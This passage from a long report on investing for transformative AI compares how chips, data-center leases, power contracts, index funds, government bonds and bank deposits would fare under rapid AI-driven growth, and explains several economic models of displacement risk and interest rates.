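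Power companies also give up some of the possible gain when they sign long contracts. In 2024 Constellation Energy agreed to sell Microsoft 20 years of power from a reactor it is restarting at Three Mile Island. The companies did not publish the price. If it stayed constant after inflation while the economy grew by 20% a year, the yearly payment's share of economic output would fall by more than 97% by the end of the contract. Constellation would then hold a residual claim on the reactor again. The reactor would be old, but the economy might badly need its power.

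### Why a data center's chips are a wasting asset

A chip brings in less each year, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Take a chip that costs $40,000 and rents for $20,000 in its first year. If its rent falls by a constant fraction d every year, the total it ever earns is:

total rent = first-year rent / d

If the rent falls 40% a year, it totals $20,000/0.40, or $50,000. If it falls 60% a year, the total is about $33,000, so the owner never recovers the price. These totals don't include electricity. If the chip costs $1,000 a year to run, its owner should switch it off once the yearly rent falls below that. This happens after six years in the 40% case and four years in the 60% case, leaving about $41,700 and $28,500 respectively after paying for electricity.

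Rental prices have fallen at very different rates. Eugene Cheah reported in *$2 H100s* (2024) that renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 but could cost about $2 in 2024. Amazon cut its list price by 44% in June 2025, nearly two years after introducing its H100 service, which works out to a fall of about 27% a year. A shortage can hold prices up, and Anthropic's costly short-term contracts in 2026 suggest that owners with spare chips were in a strong position.

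Physical wear matters less. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year, and a repair or restart fixes many of these faults.

In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over up to six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic and that large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' schedules of four to six years matched how long they used the chips.

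A chip can stay useful for six years and still lose most of its value in three. Depreciated evenly over six years, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $20,000 after three, but its remaining rent would be $10,800 in the 40% case and $2,100 in the 60% case. Burry's criticism is therefore strongest if rents fall quickly, even if the old chips keep running. Better software helps old chips hold their value by letting them do more.

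Chipmakers benefit from the same decline because customers have to buy replacements, while the owner of the chips bears the loss. CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips, had an operating profit of $52 million in the third quarter of 2025 and interest costs of $311 million. Its shares sold for $40 at its listing in March 2025 and reached $187 that June. They closed at $48.38 on November 23, 2026, after rising 22% that day.

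### Who pays if the tenants leave

A data-center lease entitles the landlord to fixed payments, so the tenant gains if computing becomes more valuable and loses if it becomes cheap, at least until the lease ends. The five largest American data-center builders divide that risk with their partners in different ways, as examples from their 2025 filings and announcements show.

| Company | Arrangement | Who loses if demand falls |
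|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $248 billion of future leases, mostly for 15 to 19 years, beside a $300 billion contract with OpenAI for about five years | Oracle's shareholders, if OpenAI does not renew |
| Meta | Leases a $27 billion campus in Louisiana and can leave after four years | Meta, up to the value it guaranteed, then the campus's investors |
| Microsoft | Rents from smaller owners, such as Nebius, for about five years | The smaller owners and their lenders, after those contracts end |
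| Alphabet | Guaranteed $3.2 billion of a smaller company's lease payments | Alphabet, if that company defaults |
| Amazon | Supplies OpenAI with $38 billion of computing over seven years | Amazon, if OpenAI cannot pay |

Chipmakers, data center owners and power suppliers also depend on their customers staying solvent. Anthropic's commitments, for example, are worth far more to its suppliers if its sales keep growing.

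Nvidia has taken on some of this risk too. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of rent and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a site in Ohio. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia has also promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips, although they can sell that capacity to others instead. In a slump, Nvidia could sell fewer chips while still owing its suppliers and covering its customers' bills. Its total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion by November, according to Shilov.

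### Railway and fiber investors

Earlier infrastructure booms often benefited users more than investors. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, as William Quinn and John Turner recount in *Boom and Bust* (2020), but the track remained in place. In the United States, railroads with about a quarter of the country's mileage were bankrupt by 1894. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that moving freight by rail instead of by the next-best means saved Americans a little under 5% of national output in 1890. Most of that saving went to shippers and consumers. Investors could still profit if they bought late enough, as holders of American railroad shares did after 1900.

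Telecommunications companies laid so much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s that less than 5% of American long-distance capacity was in use by 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt that year. Their suppliers' shareholders also did badly. Shares in Corning, which makes optical fiber, fell from over $100 to about $1 in two years. In 2000, Cisco, whose equipment directed internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company, priced at around 200 times its yearly profit. Its revenue later tripled, but its shares did not regain their 2000 closing high until December 2025. By then American output had roughly tripled, so someone who bought at the peak was left with about a third of their original share of output, before dividends.

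At 15 times its profit, Nvidia is far cheaper than Cisco was, so its shareholders need much less growth to do well. But they still need the profits to last, since Corning's shares fell so far because its orders collapsed. Data-center owners are at a disadvantage to the fiber companies because unused cable from 2001 could still carry video 15 years later, while an idle chip from 2026 will probably be worth very little after 15 years. The buildings, grid connections and power plants should last much longer.

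### If AI designs the chips and robots build the factories

Transformative AI could end the scarcity that chipmakers' profits depend on. Chip design would probably become cheap first, because it is mostly done on computers. AI could also rewrite programs to run on rival chips, which would weaken the software advantage that keeps many customers with Nvidia. Demand for manufacturing would then rise as more designers competed for the same factories, so TSMC and ASML might earn more for a while than they do now.

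Factories would take longer, because robots would have to pour concrete, install machines and learn to run delicate processes with few defects. But if robots can build more robots and chip plants, the price of a chip should eventually fall toward the cost of its materials and energy. In the earlier example, suppose the yearly cost of a chip drops from $8,000 to $1,000 while powered sites stay scarce and customers still pay $20,000. Site owners could then charge up to $19,000.

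After transformative AI, Nvidia might sell many more chips and still earn a smaller share of output. If it sold ten times as many chips at a fifth of today's price, its revenue would double, but in an economy that had grown tenfold, its share of output would fall by four-fifths. Power companies' share would be safe only while generation stayed hard to expand, since robots could also make turbines and solar panels. Lasting rents would go to owners of things robots cannot make, such as suitable land and mineral deposits, or to holders of permits that governments choose to limit.

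### The risk in Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. After an earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A blockade would be harder to endure, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and stores only enough natural gas for about two weeks. China claims the island and has not ruled out force. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war there would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output.

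Most American investors in TSMC hold depositary receipts, certificates from a US bank that represent shares held in Taiwan. They would keep their certificates in a war, but TSMC's Taiwanese factories might be idle, damaged or under another government's control. Nvidia has no factories to lose, but it would have little to sell for a time. TSMC plans to put about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips in Arizona, and the US government has bought a stake in Intel, TSMC's main American rival, but neither Intel nor the Arizona plants could quickly replace the plants in Taiwan.

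In a Taiwan crisis, companies that already owned chips elsewhere would be in a better position than TSMC or Nvidia. Few new chips would arrive, so rents on old ones could rise for years. A data center is therefore a partial hedge for shareholders in TSMC or Nvidia, provided its tenants can still pay and its government does not requisition the machines.

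## A broad index fund

A broad index fund lets investors own some of each industry when they cannot tell whether AI developers, chipmakers or power companies will earn the most. It holds hundreds or thousands of listed companies in proportion to their market value, and passes on their dividends and price changes after a small fee. Its investors have a residual claim on most of the listed economy. The fund owns the companies' shares, a custodian holds them, and the fund's manager usually votes them. American law separates a fund's assets from its manager's, so investors should keep their shares in the fund even if the manager goes bankrupt.

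### Why the fund needs no forecast

Suppose a market consists of three companies worth $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. A fund buys 0.1% of each, for $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. The smallest company then rises tenfold while the other two lose half their value. The fund's manager doesn't have to predict this or make any trades to keep 0.1% of each company. The fund is now worth $145 million, of which $100 million is in the company that rose.

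Owning every company matters because most of the market's gains come from very few of them. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers 29,754 American stocks listed between 1926 and 2025. The average stock returned more than 30,000% over its life on the market, but the median stock lost 6.9%. Shareholders as a group earned $91 trillion more than they would have from Treasury bills. Half of that came from 46 companies. The top 1,082 companies, under 4% of the total, account for all of it, because the gains and losses of the rest cancel out.

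The gains have also become more concentrated. From 2017 to 2025, 13 companies produced half of the $48 trillion gain, and Nvidia alone produced 9%. Measuring in dollars exaggerates this somewhat, since a very large company can add a trillion dollars without an unusual percentage return. Still, an investor who picked a few stocks and missed those 13 would probably have fallen far behind the market. Bessembinder warns that finding such companies in advance is very different from finding them afterward (interview quoted in Morrow, 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*).

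### What new companies take from old ones

An index fund can only buy companies that are already listed, and no investor can buy a company that doesn't exist yet. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models what this costs investors. In the model, innovation increases competition, which reduces the profits of existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The economy grows, but much of the gain goes to the founders of new companies. Existing shareholders would like to insure themselves by buying part of those companies early, but they can't because many of the founders are still children or haven't had the idea yet.

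*Drifting apart* puts numbers on the loss. In the model of Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, new companies take a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of output each year, and:

growth of existing companies' dividends = growth of total dividends − u

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so when they are small they nearly equal ordinary percentage growth. If total dividends grow by 5% and new companies receive 2% of the new total, existing companies' dividends grow by about 3%.

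An index fund buys new companies when they join the market, but it has to pay for them by selling a little of everything else it owns. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a market worth $98 trillion, and new companies worth $2 trillion then list. The fund has $0.98 trillion, so it can own only 0.98% of the enlarged $100 trillion market.

In the 50 years from 1960, dividends per share of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, grew roughly 2 percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends. Gârleanu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to new companies entering the index. An investor could have made up the difference by reinvesting dividends worth about 2% of their holding each year.

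Investors have received some compensation for this risk. *Drifting apart* attributes about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets from 1966 to 2012 to displacement risk. But that premium reflected the displacement investors feared in those years, and transformative AI could cause much more. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022) finds that more disruption makes existing companies' listed shares riskier and gives investors more reason to hold alternatives to them.

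### Returns that stay private

New companies hurt index investors less if they list while still small. Amazon was worth about $440 million when it listed in 1997, so nearly all of its growth came after index funds could own it. Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that early listing is becoming less common. By their figures, private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They call this the "privatization of returns".

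Their main explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and ideas, and less in equipment. Outsiders can count machines, but they cannot easily judge an unpublished algorithm, and publishing it would help competitors. A large investor can pay experts to examine the company in private, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the company has less reason to list. Extreme inequality would weaken that reason further, since a company that can raise all the money it needs from a few very rich people gains little by selling shares to everyone else.

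The 19% figure is an imperfect measure of what index investors miss. It covers closely held companies outside finance, including family manufacturers as well as AI startups. Index investors also own parts of some private companies indirectly, such as OpenAI through Microsoft's 27% stake. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this and add that AI could reverse the trend by making private technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

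Albrecht replied in January 2026, mostly to their claims about wages and taxes. The reply's model gives a reason to doubt that private returns would stay high, though the reply doesn't address them directly. Savers in the model supply more capital whenever it pays more than the 3% to 5% a year they require after depreciation, so an unusually profitable investment attracts money until its return falls to that level. If this happened in private markets, index investors would miss little. Trammell and Patel's gap can last only if something keeps other people's money out, such as secrecy or the cost of examining each company.

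Albrecht objects more strongly to Trammell and Patel's proposed tax on capital, arguing that people would save less, companies would have fewer machines, and wages would fall. That argument doesn't apply to their proposals to make it easier for companies to list on a stock exchange and to let banks put small savers' deposits into a wider range of investments.

### When an index fund can buy SpaceX or Anthropic

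Trammell and Patel gave xAI, which makes the Grok models, as an example of a company that ordinary American retirement savers could not own directly. Within months, SpaceX had absorbed xAI and gone public. It began trading on June 12, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, larger than that of all but six companies in the S&P 500, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI stayed private. Several index providers changed their rules to admit such companies sooner.

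| Index | Wait after listing | Other main tests for a very large company |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | At least 10% of shares available to trade; a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | Large enough to rank among the index's top 40 |
| Russell US indexes | 5 trading days | Tradable shares worth more than a threshold, $17.5 billion in May 2026 |
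| CRSP US Total Market | 5 trading days | The index's own fast-entry tests |
| S&P Total Market Index | 5 business days after the announcement | At least 10% of shares available to trade, or tradable shares worth a tenth of the 100th-largest company |

Nasdaq previously made new companies wait at least three months. Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market* describes the new rule, under which Nasdaq ranks a new company after its seventh trading day and can add it after the fifteenth. FTSE Russell set out its five-day rule in *Market Consultation* (2026). Morningstar (2026) explains that the CRSP index had used a fast track since 2011. The index added SpaceX after five days of trading.

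The S&P 500 kept its old rules in June, when S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected a shorter, six-month wait and exemptions from the profit and share-availability tests because it did not want to make exceptions for size alone. SpaceX therefore can't join before June 2027, or Anthropic before November 2027. The profit test could delay them further. According to Roytburg (2026), it kept Tesla out until the end of 2020, years after Tesla had become one of the world's most valuable companies.

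An index fund may hold very little of a company even if the index adds it within days. Most indexes weight companies by float, the value of the shares that outsiders can trade, which excludes those kept by founders and other insiders. SpaceX planned to sell less than 5% of its shares. Callan, an investment consultant, estimated that a fund covering the whole American market would start with 0.11% to 0.12% of its money in SpaceX. It would have held about 2.7% if it had weighted SpaceX by its full value. The Nasdaq-100 can count up to three times a company's float, and Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX entered that index at about 1.3%.

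If SpaceX tripled in value before its insiders sold any shares, the $115 would become $345, a gain of 0.23% on the whole investment. The $2,700 would have become $8,100, a gain of 5.4%. As insiders sell, the float grows and the fund buys more, but at the tripled price. The small float therefore matters much more to an investor in a total-market fund than whether the wait is 5 days or 15.

Waiting a year to own a newly listed company could help or hurt an investor in the S&P 500. Its shares can fall after listing, and traders who know what index funds must buy can push up the price beforehand. But a company that is rapidly improving itself could change a great deal in a year. The wait is still short compared with the time these companies spent private. SpaceX was 24 years old when it listed. Anthropic was only about five, but it was already worth $1.5 trillion.

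### Buying AI stocks as insurance

Index investors who also work for a living could lose money on their shares if new AI companies displaced the companies they own, and the same AI might take their jobs. Buying more shares in listed AI companies would insure them against some of these losses. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what that insurance would cost.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface and most of one appendix. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the rest from Chen's outline, apart from some hand corrections. The agents derived the equations, wrote the code and revised the paper repeatedly until it passed most of its automated tests.

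In the model, a typical household earns income from work and investments and can buy any listed share. It can't buy the private AI capital that other people own, such as founders' stakes and companies that do not exist yet. Each year there is a small probability p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one happens, total consumption rises by a fraction η, but the household's share of it is multiplied by φ, a number below 1. Chen sets η and φ to 0.5. Total consumption then rises by 50%, while the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

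Listed AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends from listed companies. A singularity raises this to 32%, and total dividends grow by half, so AI companies' dividends are multiplied by 3.2. Other companies' dividends are multiplied by only 1.2. The price of each kind of share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is approximately:

price / dividend = A / (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

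Here β = 0.96 measures the household's patience, γ = 4 measures its aversion to risk, and g = 2% is growth in an ordinary year. ξ is the probability that a singularity causes human extinction, and Γ is the factor by which the singularity multiplies dividends (3.2 or 1.2).

Most of the effect comes from the term (φ(1 + η))^(−γ), which equals 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. An extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after it has lost a quarter of its consumption, so the household will pay more for shares that do well when that happens.

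With p = 1% and no risk of extinction, the formula gives 13.3 for other companies. For AI companies it gives about 76, which is far too high because the formula multiplies their dividends by 3.2 at every later singularity. That is impossible once they pay 32% of all dividends. Tracking the rise in their share from one singularity to the next gives 26.5, the figure in the paper. The returns in the table follow from the same equations.

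| | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price per dollar of yearly dividends | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| Return in a year without a singularity | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Return in the year of a singularity | 152% | 32% |
| Average return, counting both | 7.3% | 9.9% |

AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, and on average they earn 2.6 percentage points less each year. The household is still right to hold them because they work like fire insurance, which loses homeowners money on average but pays out when they need it most. After ten years without a singularity, a dollar in AI companies would have grown to about $1.77, compared with $2.52 for a dollar in other companies.

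A high price for AI shares may reflect their value as insurance, rather than high expected returns or a bubble. If so, the shares are a poor purchase for anyone who doesn't need that insurance, such as a founder who already owns private AI stock.

The premium depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly probability of a singularity is 0.1% instead of 1%, AI shares and other shares sell for nearly the same multiple of dividends, 10.4 and 9.8. At 1%, with a 20% chance that a singularity causes extinction, the multiples are 20.5 and 12.0. The extinction risk reduces the premium because insurance has no value if nobody survives. Chen's paper offers little direct evidence that demand for insurance explains why real AI shares are expensive. It notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose about 50% more than the S&P 500 after 2015, but growing profits or optimism could also explain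 that.

The model also does not show how much protection a household could buy, because it assumes that the household's share of consumption halves whatever it owns. One family could do better than its neighbors by buying more AI shares. If every family tried this, they would mostly raise the price of the shares, since the private capital that gains the most would still not be for sale.

### Why the model favors transfers

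Because the market cannot provide enough insurance, Chen's paper considers having the government do it by taxing the owners of AI after a singularity and giving the money to households. Suppose the household starts with a fraction α of all consumption, the tax rate is τ, and the government wastes a fraction w of what it collects. Then:

household consumption, compared with before = (1 + η) × [φ + τ(1 − w)(1 − φα)/α]

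The first term in the brackets is what the household keeps without help, and the second is the transfer. In Chen's example, α is 0.70. With a 30% tax, the household in the basic scenario loses nothing as long as the government wastes less than about 40% of the revenue.

In Chen's other scenario, a much larger singularity raises total consumption tenfold, and the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share. Without transfers, its consumption halves. With the same 30% tax, the household would avoid a loss even if the government wasted 88% of the money. If the government wasted 27%, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before. Even a wasteful program could therefore protect households if growth were fast enough, provided the government could still collect the tax.

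Households that expect no transfer might prefer to stop AI. In one of the paper's examples, a very cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent a singularity, even though a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. The general proof of this result is wrong as written, as Chen says in the preface, but it holds if there is no risk of extinction.

### Three investors and one winner

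The value of an index fund after transformative AI would depend greatly on where the biggest winner was and when it listed. Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, of which American companies make up $60 trillion, including $10 trillion in AI companies. Output then grows tenfold. One AI company rises in value from $2 trillion to $400 trillion, other AI companies keep their original value, and all non-AI companies become six times as valuable.

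One investor owns an American index fund, another owns a world index fund, and a third owns only American AI companies. All three reinvest their dividends, and the funds can buy each company at its full weight when it lists. The table shows how much of their original share of output each investor would keep.

| Where the winner is | American fund | World fund | American AI stocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
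| Listed in the United States from the start | 118% | 95% | 408% |
| Listed in another country from the start | 52% | 94% | 10% |
| Private until worth $100 trillion, then listed in the United States | 73% | 70% | 37% |
| Always private, but a listed American non-AI company owns 27% | 70% | 66% | 10% |
| Always private, with no listed owners | 52% | 55% | 10% |

In the third row, non-AI companies have tripled in value by the time the winner lists. The world fund has grown to 2.8 times its original value, and the winner adds $100 trillion, bringing the listed market to $380 trillion. That market later grows 2.5 times, to $950 trillion. The fund therefore ends at 2.8 × 2.5 = 7 times its original value, with 70% of its original share of output.

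The investor with only AI stocks does best in the first case and worst in the other four. If all five were equally likely, that investor would still keep 95% on average, compared with 76% for the world fund and 73% for the American one. Bessembinder found the same pattern, in which one enormous gain pulls the average far above the typical result. AI stocks are also imperfect insurance, because they would pay nothing extra if a private or foreign company displaced the investor, even though the investor would need the money then.

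If an investor put a tenth of the money in AI stocks and the rest in the world fund, the result would rise from 95% to 126% in the first case and fall from 55% to about 51% in the last. These percentages depend on the invented size of the winner, but the ranking in each row depends on it less.

The world fund never does extremely well, but it is the only one of the three that keeps nearly all of its share when the winner is foreign. Vanguard expects the index behind its own world fund to add very large new companies quickly, so that fund would not have to wait a year to buy them, as an S&P 500 fund would. The 94% result also assumes that the winner's home country lets foreigners keep their shares, which is far from certain for a company worth several times today's world output.

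## Government bonds, cash, gold and bitcoin

An index fund loses part of its share of output when the most successful company stays private. Government bonds and cash avoid that problem because they are fixed claims, which pay the same sum whichever company succeeds and however large the economy becomes. How much of their share of output they keep depends mostly on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) and on how soon the holder can lend again at a new rate.

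### Why growth should raise interest rates

Economists usually link real interest rates to growth with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, the return people want for waiting even if they will be no richer later. θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

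Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. The real interest rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 21% if growth is 20%. People who expect to be 20% richer next year have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so the rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Companies that want to build data centers add to the demand for loans. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in 2024 that an AI boom would raise real rates mainly because of this corporate borrowing.

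The value of θ determines whether lenders keep their share of output.

| Growth per person | Real rate if θ = 0.5 | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 21% | 41% |

If the economy grows 20% a year, a lender who earns 21% gains slightly relative to it, while one who earns 11% falls behind by about 7.5% a year.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. A fuller version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting ½θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and growth typically misses its forecast by 20 percentage points, this lowers the interest rate by 8 percentage points.

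Fear of extinction has the opposite effect. A bond that matures after everyone has died is worthless to its owner, so a 2% yearly chance of extinction adds about 2 points to the rate that lenders demand. Some evidence suggests that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. Savings rose in Malawi after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Extinction risk may affect saving differently, because someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving still needs money in case it does, and might save more to influence the outcome.

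### How closely rates have followed growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), using professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years from surveys covering 89 countries. Most earlier researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead took real yields from inflation-linked bonds and, for countries without them, subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary yields. They also adjusted for each government's estimated default risk.

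When expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If that average held for very large changes, an increase in growth from 2% to 20% would raise a 3% real rate to about 12.5%. Lenders' share of output would then fall by about half over ten years.

That is a long extrapolation, because none of these countries expected growth anywhere near 20%. Chow and colleagues also dropped observations in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though the direction of the result was the same when they put those observations back. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so real rates also depend a good deal on other things.

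There are also theoretical exceptions. If AI keeps producing new things that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain valuable even to rich people, who would then keep saving. The same could happen if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbors'.

### What current yields can rule out

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds linked to inflation. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). In August, the government sold 30-year TIPS at a yield of 2.973% above inflation, the highest at such an auction since October 2001, according to TIPSwatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 30-year yield averaged 0.56% above inflation in 2012, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at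 30-Year Constant Maturity*.

This increase is weak evidence that investors expect an AI boom. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, as the Ramsey rule would predict if they did. But TIPSwatch attributes the rise mainly to an inflation shock, which gives investors reason to expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high. Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centers, which can raise rates even if the data centers turn out to be a mistake.

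A simple calculation shows how little a long yield reveals. Suppose the real rate would be 2% without transformative AI. With some probability, growth will jump to 20% ten years from now and the real rate will jump to 21%. Averaging the price of a 30-year bond over the two futures gives these yields:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
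| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

Investors aren't sure that the jump is coming. Yields near 3% would be consistent with a one-in-four chance of it, but equally consistent with no chance and an ordinary real rate of 3%. The 30-year yield was above 3.4% in 2001, when few investors were thinking about transformative AI.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin similarly argued that yields were far too low for markets to expect 30% growth soon with any confidence, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

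### Why yields fell when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that Treasury yields fell around major AI model releases. If good news about AI raises expected growth, they should have risen. The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on ordinary long-term Treasury bonds and on TIPS began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release and were still lower six weeks after it. For some maturities the average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is large for such a deep market.

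To check that this was not chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved earlier or later. Yields fell around the 17 releases that brought the date closer and showed no reliable change around the 13 that pushed it back. If the releases had no effect, declines as large as those around the 17 would have less than a 1% probability in a window of 15 trading days on either side. The evidence is weaker over six weeks, and it can lose statistical significance if a particular two or three releases are left out.

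If the Ramsey rule holds, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Across 30 releases, the first effect would lower expected growth by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Economists have since offered other explanations.

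Fast growth might not raise the safe interest rate, because that rate depends on the growth of bond buyers' own consumption, and the people who buy safe bonds are not the people who will get rich. If AI threatens bond buyers' wages while enriching shareholders, they will save more and accept a lower rate. In Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Someone who kept lending at a zero rate there would have 35% of their original share of output after ten years. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025), households compete to own more of the future economy, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. The two models differ mainly in who buys the bonds and why, and nobody has measured that well enough to choose between them.

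The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save most of them, which raises demand for all assets, including bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would help the government pay its debts, so lenders ask for less compensation. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in it.

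A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. That would fit Maresca's second model, since open models probably spread the gains more widely, but the finding is based on few releases.

### What a rise in rates does to existing bonds

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end. If it pays $100 in T years and the market yield is y, its price today is:

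price = 100/(1 + y)^T

At a real yield of 2%, a bond that makes a single payment of $100 in today's purchasing power after 30 years costs $55.21 (100/1.02^30). If the yield rises to 10%, the bond's price falls to $5.73, a loss of about 90%. The same rise would cut the price of a ten-year bond of this kind by 53% and a one-year bond by 7%.

An owner who waits 30 years still receives the whole $100 and keeps their purchasing power, but loses most of their share of the economy's output. At yields of 10%, new savers would get almost ten times as much as this owner for each dollar they lent.

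Short-term Treasury bills mature within a year, so their owner can soon reinvest at current rates. The next table compares someone who keeps reinvesting in bills with someone who buys a 30-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of 2.95%. In this scenario, output then grows by 20% a year, and real rates jump immediately and stay at the higher level.

| Real rate after the jump | Share kept after 10 years, bills | Share kept after 10 years, 30-year bond |
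|---|---|---|
| 21% (θ = 1) | 109% | 1% |
| 12.5% (Chow and colleagues' average) | 52% | 4% |
| 3% (no jump) | 22% | 21% |

Bills do at least as well as the long bond in every row of the table. The long bond would do better if real rates fell, as they do in Maresca's second model, because it locks in today's rate.

Treasury bills follow interest rates only if the government lets rates move. From 1942 to 1947 the Federal Reserve held their yield at 0.375% to help pay for the war. People who kept reinvesting in bills lost purchasing power every year, including 1947, when prices rose by 14%.

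### Inflation, taxes and bank deposits

A nominal bond pays a fixed number of dollars, while Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) pay more when consumer prices rise. According to *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026), a 30-year nominal zero-coupon bond yielded 5.26% in August 2026 and its inflation-linked equivalent yielded 3.02%. The two would pay the same if inflation averaged the difference, 2.24% a year, so an investor who expects higher inflation has reason to prefer TIPS.

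| Claim | If real rates jump | If inflation surges | If prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long nominal bond | Large loss | Large loss | Gain |
| Long inflation-linked bond | Large loss | Protected before tax | Protected, sometimes a gain |
| Treasury bills | Small loss, then more income | Loss until rates catch up | Gain |
| Bank deposit | More income, often late | Loss | Gain, if the bank survives |
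| Banknotes | No extra income | Loss | Gain |

The United States taxes the inflation adjustment on TIPS as income. With 10% inflation, a 3% real yield and a 25% tax rate, the bond's value grows by 13.3% before tax and just under 10% after it, so the tax takes the whole real return. According to FRED's *30-Year 0.875% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2047*, the payment at maturity shrinks if prices fall, but never below the bond's original principal. That floor helps most on a newly issued bond, because an older one may have built up years of inflation adjustments that deflation can still erase.

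Banks are slow to raise the rates they pay depositors. In late 2023 the average American savings account paid less than 0.5%, while the Federal Reserve's rate was above 5%. Higher rates can also ruin a bank that bought long bonds. Silicon Valley Bank sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion in March 2023, and its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Regulators chose to protect all the depositors, but they might not be able to if many banks failed together.

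### Borrowing at a fixed rate

A jump in rates that causes heavy losses for the owner of a long bond benefits its issuer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that anyone who thinks markets underestimate AI could borrow while real rates are low.

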